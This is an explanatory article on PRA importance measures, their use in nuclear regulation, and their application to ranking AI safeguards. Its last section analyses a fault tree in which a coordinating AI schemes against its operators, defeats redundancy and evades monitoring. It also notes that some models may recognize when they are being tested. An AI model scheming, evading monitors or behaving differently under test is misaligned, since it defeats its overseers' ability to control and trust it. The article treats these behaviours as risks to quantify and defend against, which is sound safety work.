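# Importance measures from probabilistic risk assessment and their use in ranking AI safeguards

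## The risk model and the four measures

Importance measures are numbers used to rank the parts of a system by how much each affects the chance of an accident. Reliability engineers began to define them in the late 1960s, and nuclear engineers now use them to decide which pumps, valves and operator actions deserve the most care. The four main ones are Birnbaum importance, Fussell–Vesely importance (FV), risk achievement worth (RAW) and risk reduction worth (RRW). AI developers have a similar problem because they combine several safeguards (training, filters, monitors, human review) and have limited time for each. Whether these measures would help them depends on the assumptions behind the calculations.

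All four measures are calculated from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method for estimating the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the smaller failures that combine to cause it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed its first PRAs of power plants in the 1970s. According to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a short 2016 guide, analysts start by naming the outcome to prevent, which for a power plant is damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They list the events that could start such an accident, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. Then they assume the pipe has broken, work out every combination of further failures that would lead to core damage, and add up the frequencies of those combinations.

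Strictly speaking, that sum is a frequency (accidents per year), not a probability. Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018), in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications*, choose a unit of time so short that the frequency and the probability of an accident within it are practically equal. This approximation is harmless when accidents are rare.

The combinations of failures come from a fault tree, a diagram that links component failures to the accident. The idea dates from the early 1960s, when an engineer named Watson at Bell Telephone Labs was studying the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* credits William Vesely, then at the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, with developing the theory for putting time-dependent numbers on such trees almost ten years later. The accident is called the top event, and gates connect it to the failures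 below. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if everything beneath it has failed, while an OR gate does so if any one thing beneath it has failed.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the arithmetic for the gates. For two independent failures, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities, and the probability at an OR gate is their sum minus the overlap, P(A) + P(B) − P(A)·P(B). When both probabilities are below about 0.1, analysts often leave out the overlap because it is small. This rare-event approximation can only overstate the risk.

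An invented example is a cooling system with a valve and two pumps, A and B. The valve fails with probability 0.001, and its failure alone causes the accident. The pumps fail with probabilities 0.02 and 0.05 respectively, and either can do the job alone, so they cause the accident only if both fail. In the fault tree, an OR gate at the top joins the valve to an AND gate over the pumps. A minimal cut set is a set of failures that together cause the top event, here the accident, but no longer do so if any one is removed. This tree has two: the valve by itself, and the pair of pumps.

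The probability that both pumps fail is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, the same as for the valve. Total risk is 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002 by the rare-event approximation, or 0.001999 exactly.

### Risk as a straight line

Pick one part, call its failure probability q, and leave everything else alone. Write R for the present risk, R(1) for the risk when the part is certain to fail, and R(0) for the risk when the part is perfect. The part either fails or works, so

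R = q·R(1) + (1 − q)·R(0)

Collecting the terms in q, as Haugen and Rausand do in *Importance of Basic Events*, gives

R = [R(1) − R(0)]·q + R(0)

which has the form R = a·q + b. The intercept b is the risk that would remain if the part never failed. The slope a is the difference between the risk with a dead part and the risk with a perfect one. Neither depends on q, so a graph of risk against q is a straight line. For pump A the slope is about 0.05, the chance that pump B is down, and the intercept is 0.001, the valve's contribution. Put in q = 0.02 and the line gives 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.002, as it should.

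The line requires the failures to be statistically independent, as Lambert (1975) explains in *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*. If one cause can disable both pumps (a common-cause failure), whatever changes the failure probability of pump A may also change that of pump B, and then a and b are no longer constant.

With independence in hand, all four measures are short formulas:

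- Birnbaum importance = a
- FV = a·q / R
- RAW = (a + b) / R
- RRW = R / b

Since a·q equals R − b, FV also equals 1 − b/R, which is 1 − 1/RRW. FV and RRW therefore always put parts in the same order, and reporting both adds nothing to a ranking. An engineer who knows q and R can work out any three of the four measures from the other one, because the only remaining unknown is the slope. The measures are still worth having separately because they suit different decisions, and people have historically used them with different decisions in mind.

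### Where the measures came from

The oldest measure came out of research at the University of Washington that the US Office of Naval Research supported. In *On the Importance of Components in a System* (1969), Birnbaum wanted to quantify the intuition that some components matter more than others. He gave one definition of importance for an engineer who knows only the system's design, and another for one who also knows how reliable the components are.

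When only the design is known, every combination of working and failed parts is treated as equally likely. A part's structural importance is then the fraction of combinations of the other parts in which its state determines whether the system works. In the cooling system, the valve's state matters in three of the four combinations of pump states, all except the one in which both pumps have failed. A pump's state matters in only one combination out of four, when the valve works and the other pump has failed. Once the failure probabilities are available, the fraction becomes a probability, which equals a.

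Birnbaum asked which component should get the next unit of research money, given what it costs to make each one a little more reliable. His answer, barring degenerate cases, was the component with the highest ratio of importance to cost. Haugen and Rausand suggest also using the measure to decide which failure data to improve. Good data are slow and expensive to collect, so an analyst can start with rough guesses, compute Birnbaum importance, and then look for better numbers only for the components that score high.

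They also mention as a possible weakness that a part's Birnbaum score doesn't depend on its own failure probability. A valve that fails once in a million demands gets the same score as one that fails half the time, if they sit in the same place in the same tree. This is because the score is the slope of the line relating overall risk to the part's failure probability, and a straight line has the same slope everywhere.

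FV does take the part's own probability into account. Lambert credits it to Vesely, by then at the NRC, and to Jerry Fussell of the University of Tennessee. In *How to Hand-Calculate System Reliability and Safety Characteristics*, Fussell (1975) gave a simple method for calculating component importance along with system reliability. The method assumed independent failures, and its results were pessimistic, usually by very little.

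The original definition of FV uses cut sets. FV is the probability, given that the accident has happened, that at least one minimal cut set containing the part has failed. Lambert noted that a part can contribute to the failure without being critical to it. If a cut set that does not contain the part has also failed, repairing the part would not restore the system. He listed a separate measure for the critical case, criticality importance, which equals a·q/R, the fraction by which the risk would fall if the part were perfect.

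Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, report that some authors use "Fussell–Vesely" for the cut-set definition and others for the fractional fall in risk. The two measures are equal under the rare-event approximation, because risk is then a plain sum over cut sets and making a part perfect removes exactly the terms that contain it. In the cooling system, the exact values differ only slightly, at 0.50025 by cut sets and 0.49975 by fractional fall.

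The two versions of FV differ noticeably when failures are common. Bäckström and colleagues use a system of three parts in which any two failures cause the accident. If all three parts fail, the cut-set definition counts the event toward part A, even though the failures of B and C would have caused the accident without it. When each part has a failure probability of 0.1, the cut-set FV of any one of them is 0.68, while the fractional fall in risk is 0.64. At a failure probability of 0.5, the two figures are 0.75 and 0.50. Bäckström and colleagues, who work for the PRA software company RiskSpectrum, recommend the fractional version for setting priorities because it has a clear physical meaning and software can now calculate it exactly. This seems right, because an engineer choosing what to fix needs to know how much each fix would help, which a·q/R measures.

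*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the NRC, introduced RRW and RAW together to evaluate the containment and safety functions of nuclear plants. It gave the two measures separate uses, which a single ranking would have mixed up. RRW was for choosing improvements, because it shows how much lower the risk could go. RAW was for reliability assurance and maintenance, which aim to keep the plant's risk as low as it already is. A very reliable part can deserve a great deal of maintenance to keep it that way, even though improving it further would reduce the risk very little.

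Two years later, *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) applied the worths to a set of existing plant assessments. The values varied by orders of magnitude within and between plants. The systems, components and human actions that mattered most for reducing risk were not necessarily the ones that mattered most for controlling it.

According to Vrbanić and colleagues, the 1983 report defined each worth as both a difference and a ratio. The difference version of RAW is R(1) − R, the rise in risk if the part is certain to fail. The difference version of RRW is R − R(0), the fall in risk if the part is perfect. When the two are added, R cancels and leaves R(1) − R(0), which is Birnbaum importance. The 1983 report's contribution was to separate the two worths that this 1969 measure combines.

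Vrbanić and colleagues point out that RAW has no proper definition for the events that start an accident, such as the broken pipe. The model expresses these events as frequencies, and setting a frequency to 1 means one break per unit of time, so RAW would depend on whether the unit was hours or years.

### The valve and the pumps

Here are the four measures for the cooling system, rounded.

| Part | Failure probability | Birnbaum | FV | RRW | RAW |
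|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 500 |
| Pump A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 | 25.5 |
| Pump B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2 | 10.5 |

By FV and RRW the three parts tie. By RAW and Birnbaum the valve is far ahead.

The valve and the two pumps tie on FV because making any one of them perfect halves the risk. A perfect valve removes its own 0.001 and leaves the pumps' 0.001. If either pump is perfect, the pair can never fail together, which also removes 0.001. An engineer who could make only one part perfect would have no reason, on risk alone, to prefer any of them. The three FVs add up to 1.5 because the pumps share a cut set and each is credited with all of it, but perfecting both pumps reduces risk no more than perfecting one.

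A part's RAW is the risk when that part has failed, divided by the present risk of 0.002. If the valve has failed, the accident is certain, so the valve's RAW is 1 / 0.002 = 500. If pump A has failed, the plant relies on pump B and the valve, so the risk is 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.051 and the RAW is 25.5. If pump B has failed, the more reliable pump still works, so the risk is only 0.021 and the RAW is 10.5. Pump A scores higher than pump B despite being more reliable, because losing a part raises the risk in proportion to how unreliable its backup is, and pump A has the less reliable backup.

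A little algebra shows why the two rankings must come apart. Substituting the formulas into one another gives

RAW = 1 + FV·(1 − q)/q

Two parts with the same FV will have the same RAW only if they have the same failure probability, q. Dividing by a small q makes RAW very large. The valve and pump A each account for half of the risk, but the valve's failure probability is twenty times lower, so losing the valve would add about twenty times as much risk as losing pump A. Because FV cannot exceed 1, the same formula implies that RAW cannot exceed 1/q, which is 1000 for the valve, 50 for pump A and 20 for pump B. Vrbanić and colleagues derive this limit from the relation between RAW and RRW, and explain that unreliable components cannot have a huge RAW because the present risk already includes their unreliability.

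Birnbaum importance ranks the parts in the same order as RAW here. RAW equals 1 + a·(1 − q)/R, and R is the same for every part, so the two rankings are nearly identical when q is small. They can differ more when parts fail often. If the failure of any one of a system's several parts causes the accident, every part has a RAW of exactly 1/R, even if their failure probabilities and Birnbaum scores are very different.

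Birnbaum importance and FV rank the parts differently, though either could serve someone who wants to reduce risk. Since no part can be made perfect, suppose a maintenance programme could take 0.0005 off the failure probability of one part. This would lower total risk by about 0.0005, a quarter of the whole, if applied to the valve, but by only 0.000025, just over 1%, if applied to pump A. The Birnbaum ranking is therefore correct for equal absolute changes. But taking 0.0005 off the valve's failure probability halves it. Halving pump A's failure probability, from 0.02 to 0.01, also lowers total risk by 0.0005, as does halving pump B's. FV is therefore correct for equal proportional changes, because cutting any part's failure probability by some percentage lowers total risk by that percentage times FV.

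The fair comparison depends on how engineering effort reduces failures. FV is the better guide if a better inspection schedule tends to remove the same share of failures whatever the part, and Birnbaum importance is better if the reductions are similar in absolute size. Often neither holds, and then the right procedure is the one from 1969, which divides the risk reduction from improving each part by what the improvement would cost. RAW is for other decisions, namely when to schedule tests and whether the plant may keep running while a part is out for repair. Laitonen and Niemelä of the Finnish nuclear regulator likewise argue in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* that the right criterion depends on the decision and that more than one measure is sometimes useful.

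They also point out that engineers prioritize a critical component partly to make it more reliable, and that its importance measures change once they succeed. The change can go in an unexpected direction. Suppose that better maintenance halves the valve's failure probability to 0.0005. Total risk drops by a quarter, to 0.0015. The valve's FV falls from a half to a third, as expected, but its RAW rises from 500 to about 667, because the plant now starts from a lower risk and a failed valve still means a certain accident. Vrbanić and colleagues get the same one-third rise in RAW in an example with different numbers.

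Vrbanić and colleagues prefer to leave the valve as it is and add a backup, because better maintenance alone can leave a plant over-reliant on one very good part. Even a backup valve that fails half of the time also brings total risk R down to 0.0015, and the RAW of the original valve then falls to about 334, since losing it is no longer fatal by itself. The two plants have the same R, but if the original valve turns out to be less reliable than anyone thought, risk rises less in the plant with the backup.

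## How nuclear regulation uses the measures and where they mislead

A nuclear plant has too many valves, pumps and breakers to give every one the most careful treatment. American plants traditionally divided them into safety-related equipment and everything else, and the NRC required extra testing, inspection and documentation for the safety-related equipment. Since November 2004, the federal rule *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, usually called 10 CFR 50.69, has let owners sort equipment a second time, by how much it matters to safety, and drop many of the extra requirements for equipment that matters little. If an owner drops them for a safety-related valve, the owner must still test it periodically and be reasonably confident that it would work in an accident. The sorting can also add work, because owners must monitor the performance of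 any equipment outside the safety-related list that turns out to matter.

The rule itself contains no thresholds. It requires a peer-reviewed PRA, the preservation of defence in depth (protection by several layers), and a panel of experts to assign the categories. The numbers come from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, whose 2005 guide makes a part a candidate for the significant category if it meets any one of these tests:

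- its FV, summed over all the ways it can fail, is above 0.005
- its RAW is above 2
- the RAW of a common-cause failure that includes it is above 20

A part counts as significant if it contributes more than half a percent of the risk (an FV above 0.005) or if losing it would more than double the risk (a RAW above 2). NEI gives the example of a valve with six failure modes, three of them shared with other valves. No single mode has an FV above 0.004, but the six add up to 0.011, so the valve qualifies. It also qualifies on RAW, because the failure of all three valves together has a RAW of 54.

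A part that passes these tests must also be rated low in importance for fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown periods before it officially counts as unimportant. If it is safety-related, it must also be rated low in a separate check of defence in depth. The panel then makes the final decision. It can promote a part to the significant category, but it can demote one only if it finds that the analysts evaluated the part wrongly, in which case they must redo the evaluation.

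The NRC endorsed the guide for trial use in May 2006, with clarifications. Twenty years later that is still the latest revision, according to the NRC's list *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, although a June 2025 review identified issues for future consideration. In 2026 the NRC proposed a large overhaul of reactor rules, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The proposal lists no change to 50.69 among its major provisions, but it would extend the same idea to quality assurance by making requirements depend on a part's contribution to risk.

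### Where to draw the line

Before any of this was in force, the NRC asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, whether importance measures were suitable for this use. The committee's reply, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary" and the thresholds a matter of choice. It quoted a rule then in use that rated a part "high" if FV was above 0.005 and RAW above 2, or if FV was above 0.1, or if RAW was above 100. Other plants used different thresholds, some put more weight on RAW than on FV, and nobody knew how any of these choices related to the frequency of core damage.

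The choice can decide a part's category. A part that fails once in 10,000 demands and has an FV of 0.002 has a RAW of about 21. Under the rule in the committee's letter, it is not "high", because its FV is too small for the combined test and its RAW is too small to count alone. Under the NEI guide, it is significant because a RAW above 2 is enough.

The formula that links the two measures, RAW = 1 + FV·(1 − q)/q, also shows how the NEI thresholds compare. RAW exceeds 2 when FV exceeds q/(1 − q), which is almost equal to q for a reliable part. The RAW test is therefore stricter for parts that fail less than about once in 200 demands, and the FV test is stricter for less reliable parts. Laitonen and Niemelä trace the view that FV and RAW have no direct relation to a 1998 exchange in a reliability journal. Cheok, Parry and Sherry began it with *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory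 applications* (1998), Vesely replied with "supplemental viewpoints", and the three answered him in a one-page *Response* (1998). The view is true only for someone who doesn't know the part's failure probability, but anyone who has calculated FV must know it.

Uncertainty in the failure data makes it even harder to tell important parts from unimportant ones. In *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, Borgonovo and Smith varied the inputs to a risk model of NASA lunar missions over their plausible ranges. The resulting ranges of RAW overlapped so much that a decision-maker could not tell with certainty which parts were important. NEI addresses this by repeating the calculation with human-error and common-cause probabilities at the high and low ends of their ranges, and it cites an industry study that found this adequate.

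Both measures are also ratios. An FV of 0.005 means one core-damage accident in two million years at a plant where one is expected every 10,000 years, and one in 200 million years at a plant a hundred times safer. A part with that FV gets the same category at both plants. Improving one part of a plant can therefore push another over the threshold, as Laitonen and Niemelä show with a pump, a valve and a pipe connected in a row, where the failure of any one stops the flow. The pipe is by far the most reliable, with an FV of 0.001 and a RAW of 99. Adding a second pump and valve alongside the first pair cuts the system's failure probability from about 0.01 to 0.00002. The pipe is just as reliable as before, but its FV is now 0.47 and its RAW 47,400.

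They then make the pipe ten times more reliable, and after that the second pump. With thresholds of 0.1 for FV and 1000 for RAW, the last improvement moves the second valve straight from the low category to the high one, even though its failure probability and Birnbaum importance have not changed. Laitonen and Niemelä therefore prefer to plot Birnbaum importance against failure probability, so that a part moves on the chart only if it or its backups have changed. The new scores are correct, since the pipe did account for nearly half of the remaining risk. But an owner who reads them as a sign of danger would worry about a plant that had just become much safer. Since 50.69 requires owners to review their categories at least every second refuelling outage, such shifts can occur in practice.

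An absolute limit would avoid this. *RAI Responses on TR 3002025288* (Ferrante, 2025) discusses a proposal from the Electric Power Research Institute for pipes and other parts that hold pressure. One of the proposal's criteria would rate a part low if it contributes less than one core-damage accident per million years. By itself, though, that limit would let fifty parts just below it add up to about one accident every 20,000 years.

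### Parts that matter together

With relative thresholds too, a group can be significant even though none of its members is. The committee listed this weakness first. Suppose a plant has 50 valves, no two in the same cut set, and each has an FV of 0.004, a failure probability of 0.01 and therefore a RAW of about 1.4. Every valve passes both NEI tests for individual parts, so the owner might relax inspections on all 50, which together account for 20% of the risk. If the lighter inspections tripled the failure probability of one valve, risk would rise by only 0.8%, but tripling it for all 50 would raise risk by 40%.

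Adding up the FVs works here only because the valves never share a cut set. The two pumps in the cooling system do share one, so neglecting both raises risk more than their individual scores imply. Doubling one pump's failure probability raises total risk from 0.002 to 0.003. Doubling both quadruples the chance that they fail together and raises total risk to 0.005. Cheok and colleagues concluded that the importance of a group has no simple relationship to the importance of its individual components, and that some common measures are therefore unrealistic guides to how risk changes with the inputs.

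The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards preferred, wherever possible, to skip the ranking and calculate how the whole decision would change the risk. The difficulty with equipment categories was that nobody had quantified how much less reliable a valve becomes when its owner inspects it less. NEI assumes a figure instead. After sorting the parts, the owner multiplies the failure probabilities of all the low-significance ones by the same factor and checks that total risk stays acceptable. This check would detect the problem with the 50 valves. NEI considers such a simultaneous decline in reliability extremely unlikely, because a plant would notice and correct the extra failures long before every part was affected.

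Another remedy is to choose parts as a set from the start. Some plant owners told the committee that they were using Top Event Prevention Analysis instead of importance measures. This method looks for combinations of working parts that are enough to prevent the accident. The cooling system has two such success paths, the valve with pump A and the valve with pump B. An owner who maintains either path has at least one well-maintained part in every minimal cut set. For more depth, an owner can maintain two parts in every cut set that has two, which here means maintaining all three parts.

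Under this method, the owner could neglect all 50 valves only if each of their cut sets contained something else on the protected list. The committee agreed that the method may be good for defence in depth. Youngblood offered it in *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases* (1998) as an answer to the difficulty of interpreting categories based on importance measures, and developed it further in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024). It identifies which parts are sufficient but not which of them to fix first, and it still depends on the fault tree being right.

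### What the model leaves out

The committee also warned that an incomplete PRA distorts every score calculated from it. It named fires, human performance, and operation at low power or during shutdown as areas that analysts often covered incompletely. Suppose a fire could also disable the cooling system if a fire door fails, and that this adds 0.002 to the risk. With fires in the model, total risk is 0.004 and the valve's FV is 0.25. Leaving fires out doubles the valve's FV to 0.5 and omits the fire door, which should have the highest FV, from the list.

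Exaggerating a hazard makes everything unrelated to it look less important. When a pessimistic flooding analysis dominates the risk, NEI tells owners to calculate the measures both with and without the floods. If a hazard has no PRA, NEI's guide treats all the equipment the plant relies on against that hazard as significant. This gives owners who want relief from the requirements a reason to build the missing model.

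Leaving out an event with a low importance score can distort a model's results. Zhu (2004), in *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, examined whether a cooling-water pump at a pressurized water reactor could be out of service for 100 hours instead of 25. In the full model, two events, each the failure of a pair of pumps from a shared cause, had fairly low FV and RAW. When Zhu removed them, the model greatly underestimated how much the longer outage would add to the risk of core damage.

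### Failures with a shared cause

Two pumps that each fail with probability 0.01 will both fail with probability 0.0001 if their failures are independent. Often they aren't, because the same technician services both pumps, or both contain the same faulty seal. The simplest correction is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables its duplicate. With a beta factor of 0.1, each pump has a probability of 0.001 of failing from the shared cause and 0.009 of failing by itself. The probability of losing both is then 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.00108, about eleven times the figure for independent failures. A third identical pump would barely help if the shared cause disabled that one too.

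The shared cause changes the importance measures as well as the risk. If the pumps were independent and nothing else could fail, making either one perfect would remove all the risk. With the shared cause in the model, eliminating pump A's independent failures removes only 7.5% of the risk. The remaining 92.5% comes from the shared cause, and reducing it requires changing the seal or the servicing.

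RAW can also mislead. Borgonovo and Smith point out that standard software often calculates it by setting one failure probability to 1 and leaving the others unchanged, which is wrong when failures are dependent. If an operator finds pump A broken, the probability that pump B is also broken rises to about 0.11 (0.00108 divided by 0.01), but the shortcut leaves it at 0.01. The shortcut is correct if the operator deliberately took a healthy pump A out of service, because that is no evidence about pump B.

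The shared fraction is hard to estimate well. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describe the data as sparse, generic and slow to reflect new equipment, and for new reactor designs there may be none. For a pair of emergency diesel generators, the current industry figure is that 1.38% of failure events disable both. If each generator failed once in a hundred demands, even this small fraction would make shared failures more common than coincidental ones. Bui and colleagues simulated forty years of fatigue and repair in one small coupling on the generators. The largest source of uncertainty in their estimate was how often technicians repaired the coupling imperfectly, which contributed much more than the physics of the metal.

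Power-plant PRAs usually model shared-cause failures within a system, such as two identical pumps failing together, but not those that affect several systems. NEI's guide justified this omission by stating that differences in design and operating conditions make such failures negligible. The NRC told owners not to rely on that discussion. Relaxing inspections could make these failures more likely, and NEI's test of raising many failure probabilities at once cannot detect this because those failures are not in the model. The NRC instead relies on owners to monitor their equipment, find the common causes and correct them.

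### Sabotage

The NRC's 1986 safety goal policy set numerical objectives for the risk from nuclear plants, but excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the agency saw no basis for measuring those risks. *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors* (Smith, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the agency handled them through fixed security requirements, meant to keep the risk at what it considered a very low level. A federal court later accepted this reasoning in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, where a citizens' group wanted the agency to consider sabotage in its environmental review of a plant.

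Attacks are hard to fit into the calculation, as the cooling system shows. Records of pump failures cannot be used to estimate how often someone will try to break the pumps. A saboteur who disabled the first pump would also try to disable the second, so multiplying 0.02 by 0.05 does not give the probability of losing both in an attack. An attacker can also study the plant and choose the easiest cut set to complete, which may almost never occur by accident. Better protection of one cut set may lead the attacker to choose another.

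In June 2026 the NRC proposed to replace several prescriptive security rules with performance-based, risk-informed ones. Smith and colleagues describe a risk-informed approach that compares attack scenarios by how difficult they would be to carry out and how bad the consequences would be, instead of starting from the probability of an attack. A plant can then begin with the attacks that are both easy and severe.

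## Applying the measures to AI safeguards

*Delegation Risk*, apparently by the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, is a framework for managing the risk of delegating work to employees, contractors or AI agents. Its main idea is to split work among many limited components instead of trusting one powerful AI, so a developer who follows it has to decide which components deserve the most care.

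The Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear Safety* proposes applying two measures from nuclear engineering to AI components. FV would show which components matter most, and RAW would measure the impact if an attacker compromised one of them. *Nuclear Safety* recommends focusing resources on components with a high RAW.

The framework's example is a fault tree whose top event is harmful code reaching production, the live version of a piece of software. An OR gate joins three paths, and each path requires everything in it to happen:

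- **Path 1, every check fails:** code review misses the problem (0.01), static analysis, which scans code without running it, misses it too (0.01), the tests pass the bad code (0.01), and a human approves it (0.1).
- **Path 2, the coordinating AI works against its operators:** it schemes (0.001), defeats the redundancy (0.01) and evades monitoring (0.01).
- **Path 3, labelled human error:** a human overrides the checks (0.01) and has malicious intent (0.0001).

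These probabilities are illustrative, and the framework gives no source for them. Multiplying them gives one in ten million each for paths 1 and 2, and one in a million for path 3. The total is 1.2 in a million per year, slightly above the example's target of less than one in a million.

The framework recommends FV and RAW without calculating either. The formulas for the cooling system give these values:

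| Event | Path | Probability | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious intent | 3 | 0.0001 | 0.83 | 8,300 |
| Human override | 3 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 83.5 |
| Coordinator schemes | 2 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 84 |
| Redundancy defeated | 2 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 9.25 |
| Monitoring evaded | 2 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 9.25 |
| Code review fails | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 9.25 |
| Static analysis fails | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 9.25 |
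| Tests pass bad code | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 9.25 |
| Human approves | 1 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 1.75 |

The FV values show that only work on path 3 can bring the system under its target. A perfect code review would remove 8.3% of the risk. Even if paths 1 and 2 both became impossible, the remaining risk would be exactly one in a million, which is not below the target. The framework also recommends investing in path 3, but only because it is the largest of the three.

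Following RAW would give different priorities. Scheming by the coordinator and human override have almost the same RAW, although eliminating overrides would remove ten times as much risk as eliminating scheming. The RAW for scheming is still useful to a developer who can't rule scheming out. If the coordinator did scheme, only redundancy and monitoring would still protect against failure on that path, and the risk would be about one in 10,000.

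The right response to the RAW of 8,300 for malicious intent is less clear. A high RAW for a working valve is a reason for a plant owner to keep it in good condition, but an employee's intentions can't be maintained that way. The practical response is to make overrides harder, for instance by requiring a second person to agree, but this addresses an event whose RAW is a hundred times lower.

### The least reliable layer

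Eight of the nine events rank as "high" under the example rule that the NRC's advisory committee quoted. Human approval, the least reliable layer in the tree, is the exception because its RAW is below 2.

If the developer dropped human approval, path 1 would become ten times as likely, because approval had been stopping nine bad changes in ten, and total risk would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 in a million. Dropping code review would make path 1 a hundred times as likely and raise the total to 11.1 in a million. The limit of 1/q on RAW applies here as it did to the pumps, so a layer that misses one bad change in ten can't have a RAW above 10, wherever it sits in the tree.

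Human approval can still be worth improving. It has the same FV as code review, so halving either miss rate would lower total risk by about 4%. Halving may well be easier for human approval, since a reviewer who misses one bad change in ten might improve a lot with more time or smaller changes to read. If both miss rates could be cut by the same absolute amount, improving code review would lower risk more, because its Birnbaum importance is ten times higher.

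The NEI guide would rate all nine events as significant because each has an FV above 0.005, which is enough to qualify. NEI chose that threshold for plants with thousands of parts, where half a percent of the risk is a lot for one valve. It is too low to exclude any event in a tree with three cut sets.

### How far the ranking depends on the numbers

Suppose human overrides turn out to be rarer than the example assumes, at 0.001 instead of 0.01. Path 3 then falls to 0.1 in a million, the same as each of the other two, and the total falls to 0.3 in a million. The FV of human override and malicious intent drops from 0.83 to 0.33, and the FV of everything else rises to 0.33. There is no longer any reason to start with path 3. Human approval now has a RAW of 4 and counts as "high", although human approval itself has not changed.

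If the developer achieved this by restricting overrides, the new ranking is right for the safer system. But if someone only corrected a bad guess, the old ranking was already wrong. The calculation is the same in both cases, so its accuracy depends on the original estimate of 0.01.

The tree also leaves out how often harmful changes occur. A nuclear PRA would start from the equivalent number, such as the frequency of broken pipes. The probabilities in path 1 are most naturally read as miss rates, meaning the chance that each check lets a given harmful change through. Multiplying them by the number of harmful changes per year gives a risk per year, so the example's total is correct only if there is about one such change a year. With 1,000 a year, and paths 2 and 3 unchanged, path 1 would account for 99% of the risk and human override would hardly matter.

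### Where the probabilities could come from

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear & Aerospace PRA* lists importance measures among the tools that transfer well to AI, but it lists failure-rate databases and the assumption of independent failures among the things that don't. The measures depend on both, because FV and RAW are calculated from failure rates and multiplying probabilities along a path requires independence. The arithmetic transfers, but the developer has to find the inputs elsewhere.

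A developer could measure some of these miss rates, for example by planting harmful changes in the code and counting how many each check misses. If code review missed ten out of 1,000, its miss rate would be between about 0.005 and 0.018 with 95% confidence, provided that real harmful changes resemble the planted ones. That estimate would be accurate enough for a ranking.

The same method can't supply a probability that the coordinator schemes. If every copy of the coordinator runs the same model, 0.001 is closer to a measure of how strongly someone believes that the model would scheme at all than to the fraction of copies that are scheming. Another assessor might reasonably say 0.01, which would make path 2 as large as path 3.

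Experts can supply numbers of this kind. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and have tested it most thoroughly on AI-assisted cyberattacks. They estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The Delegation Risk tree has no estimate for the frequency of attempts. Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity, and a computer simulation combines the ranges into a distribution for the total damage.

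The experts also estimate how each quantity would change with an AI model's scores on chosen benchmarks, so that analysts can update the risk when a new model comes out. Because few people know both AI and the relevant field of attack, Murray and colleagues have also tried using language models as estimators. They acknowledge that they have little data on actual harm from AI to check the results against.

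In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. They argue that precise figures aren't available for rare or unprecedented events. Assessors also write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

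Bands like these would partly preserve the ranking in the code example. If each of the nine probabilities is known only to within a band one order of magnitude wide, centred on the example's figure, path 3 could account for anywhere from less than 1% of the risk to more than 99.9%. But reaching either extreme requires every estimate to be wrong in the direction that pushes path 3's share that way. If the true values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in their bands on a logarithmic scale, path 3 is still the largest contributor at least 85% of the time. Estimates this uncertain are good enough for deciding where to look first, but useless for testing whether an FV is above 0.005.

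### Whether AI systems fit a fault tree

Wisakanto and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, which better numbers wouldn't remove. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, find out how often each fails, and combine the results. But modern AI models, they write, "cannot be easily broken into smaller mechanistic subcomponents". An AI system may also fail in ways missing from the diagram, and its behaviour can change with each new release or round of training.

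This objection applies more strongly to a fault tree of a model than to a fault tree of the safeguards around it. Code review, tests and human approval are separate steps that a developer can add, remove and measure. The Delegation Risk tree represents everything inside the model as one event, "coordinator schemes", and doesn't show which part of training to improve. It also has no branch for failures that its designers didn't think of, so those failures can't receive a score.

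There is no agreement yet on what should replace or supplement fault trees. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and other structures, and reports no consensus on which one suits which kind of AI risk. Two groups that model the same scenario with different structures may not be able to compare their results. Two of the paper's co-authors, Wisakanto and Murray, have proposed methods of their own.

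The workshop also took a fairly bleak view of the available evidence. Benchmarks show whether a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or what harm would follow. They also stop distinguishing between models once most score near the top, and some models may recognize that they are being tested. Incident reports are selective and often don't record what the AI contributed. Experts need data from one of these sources before they can give informed estimates.

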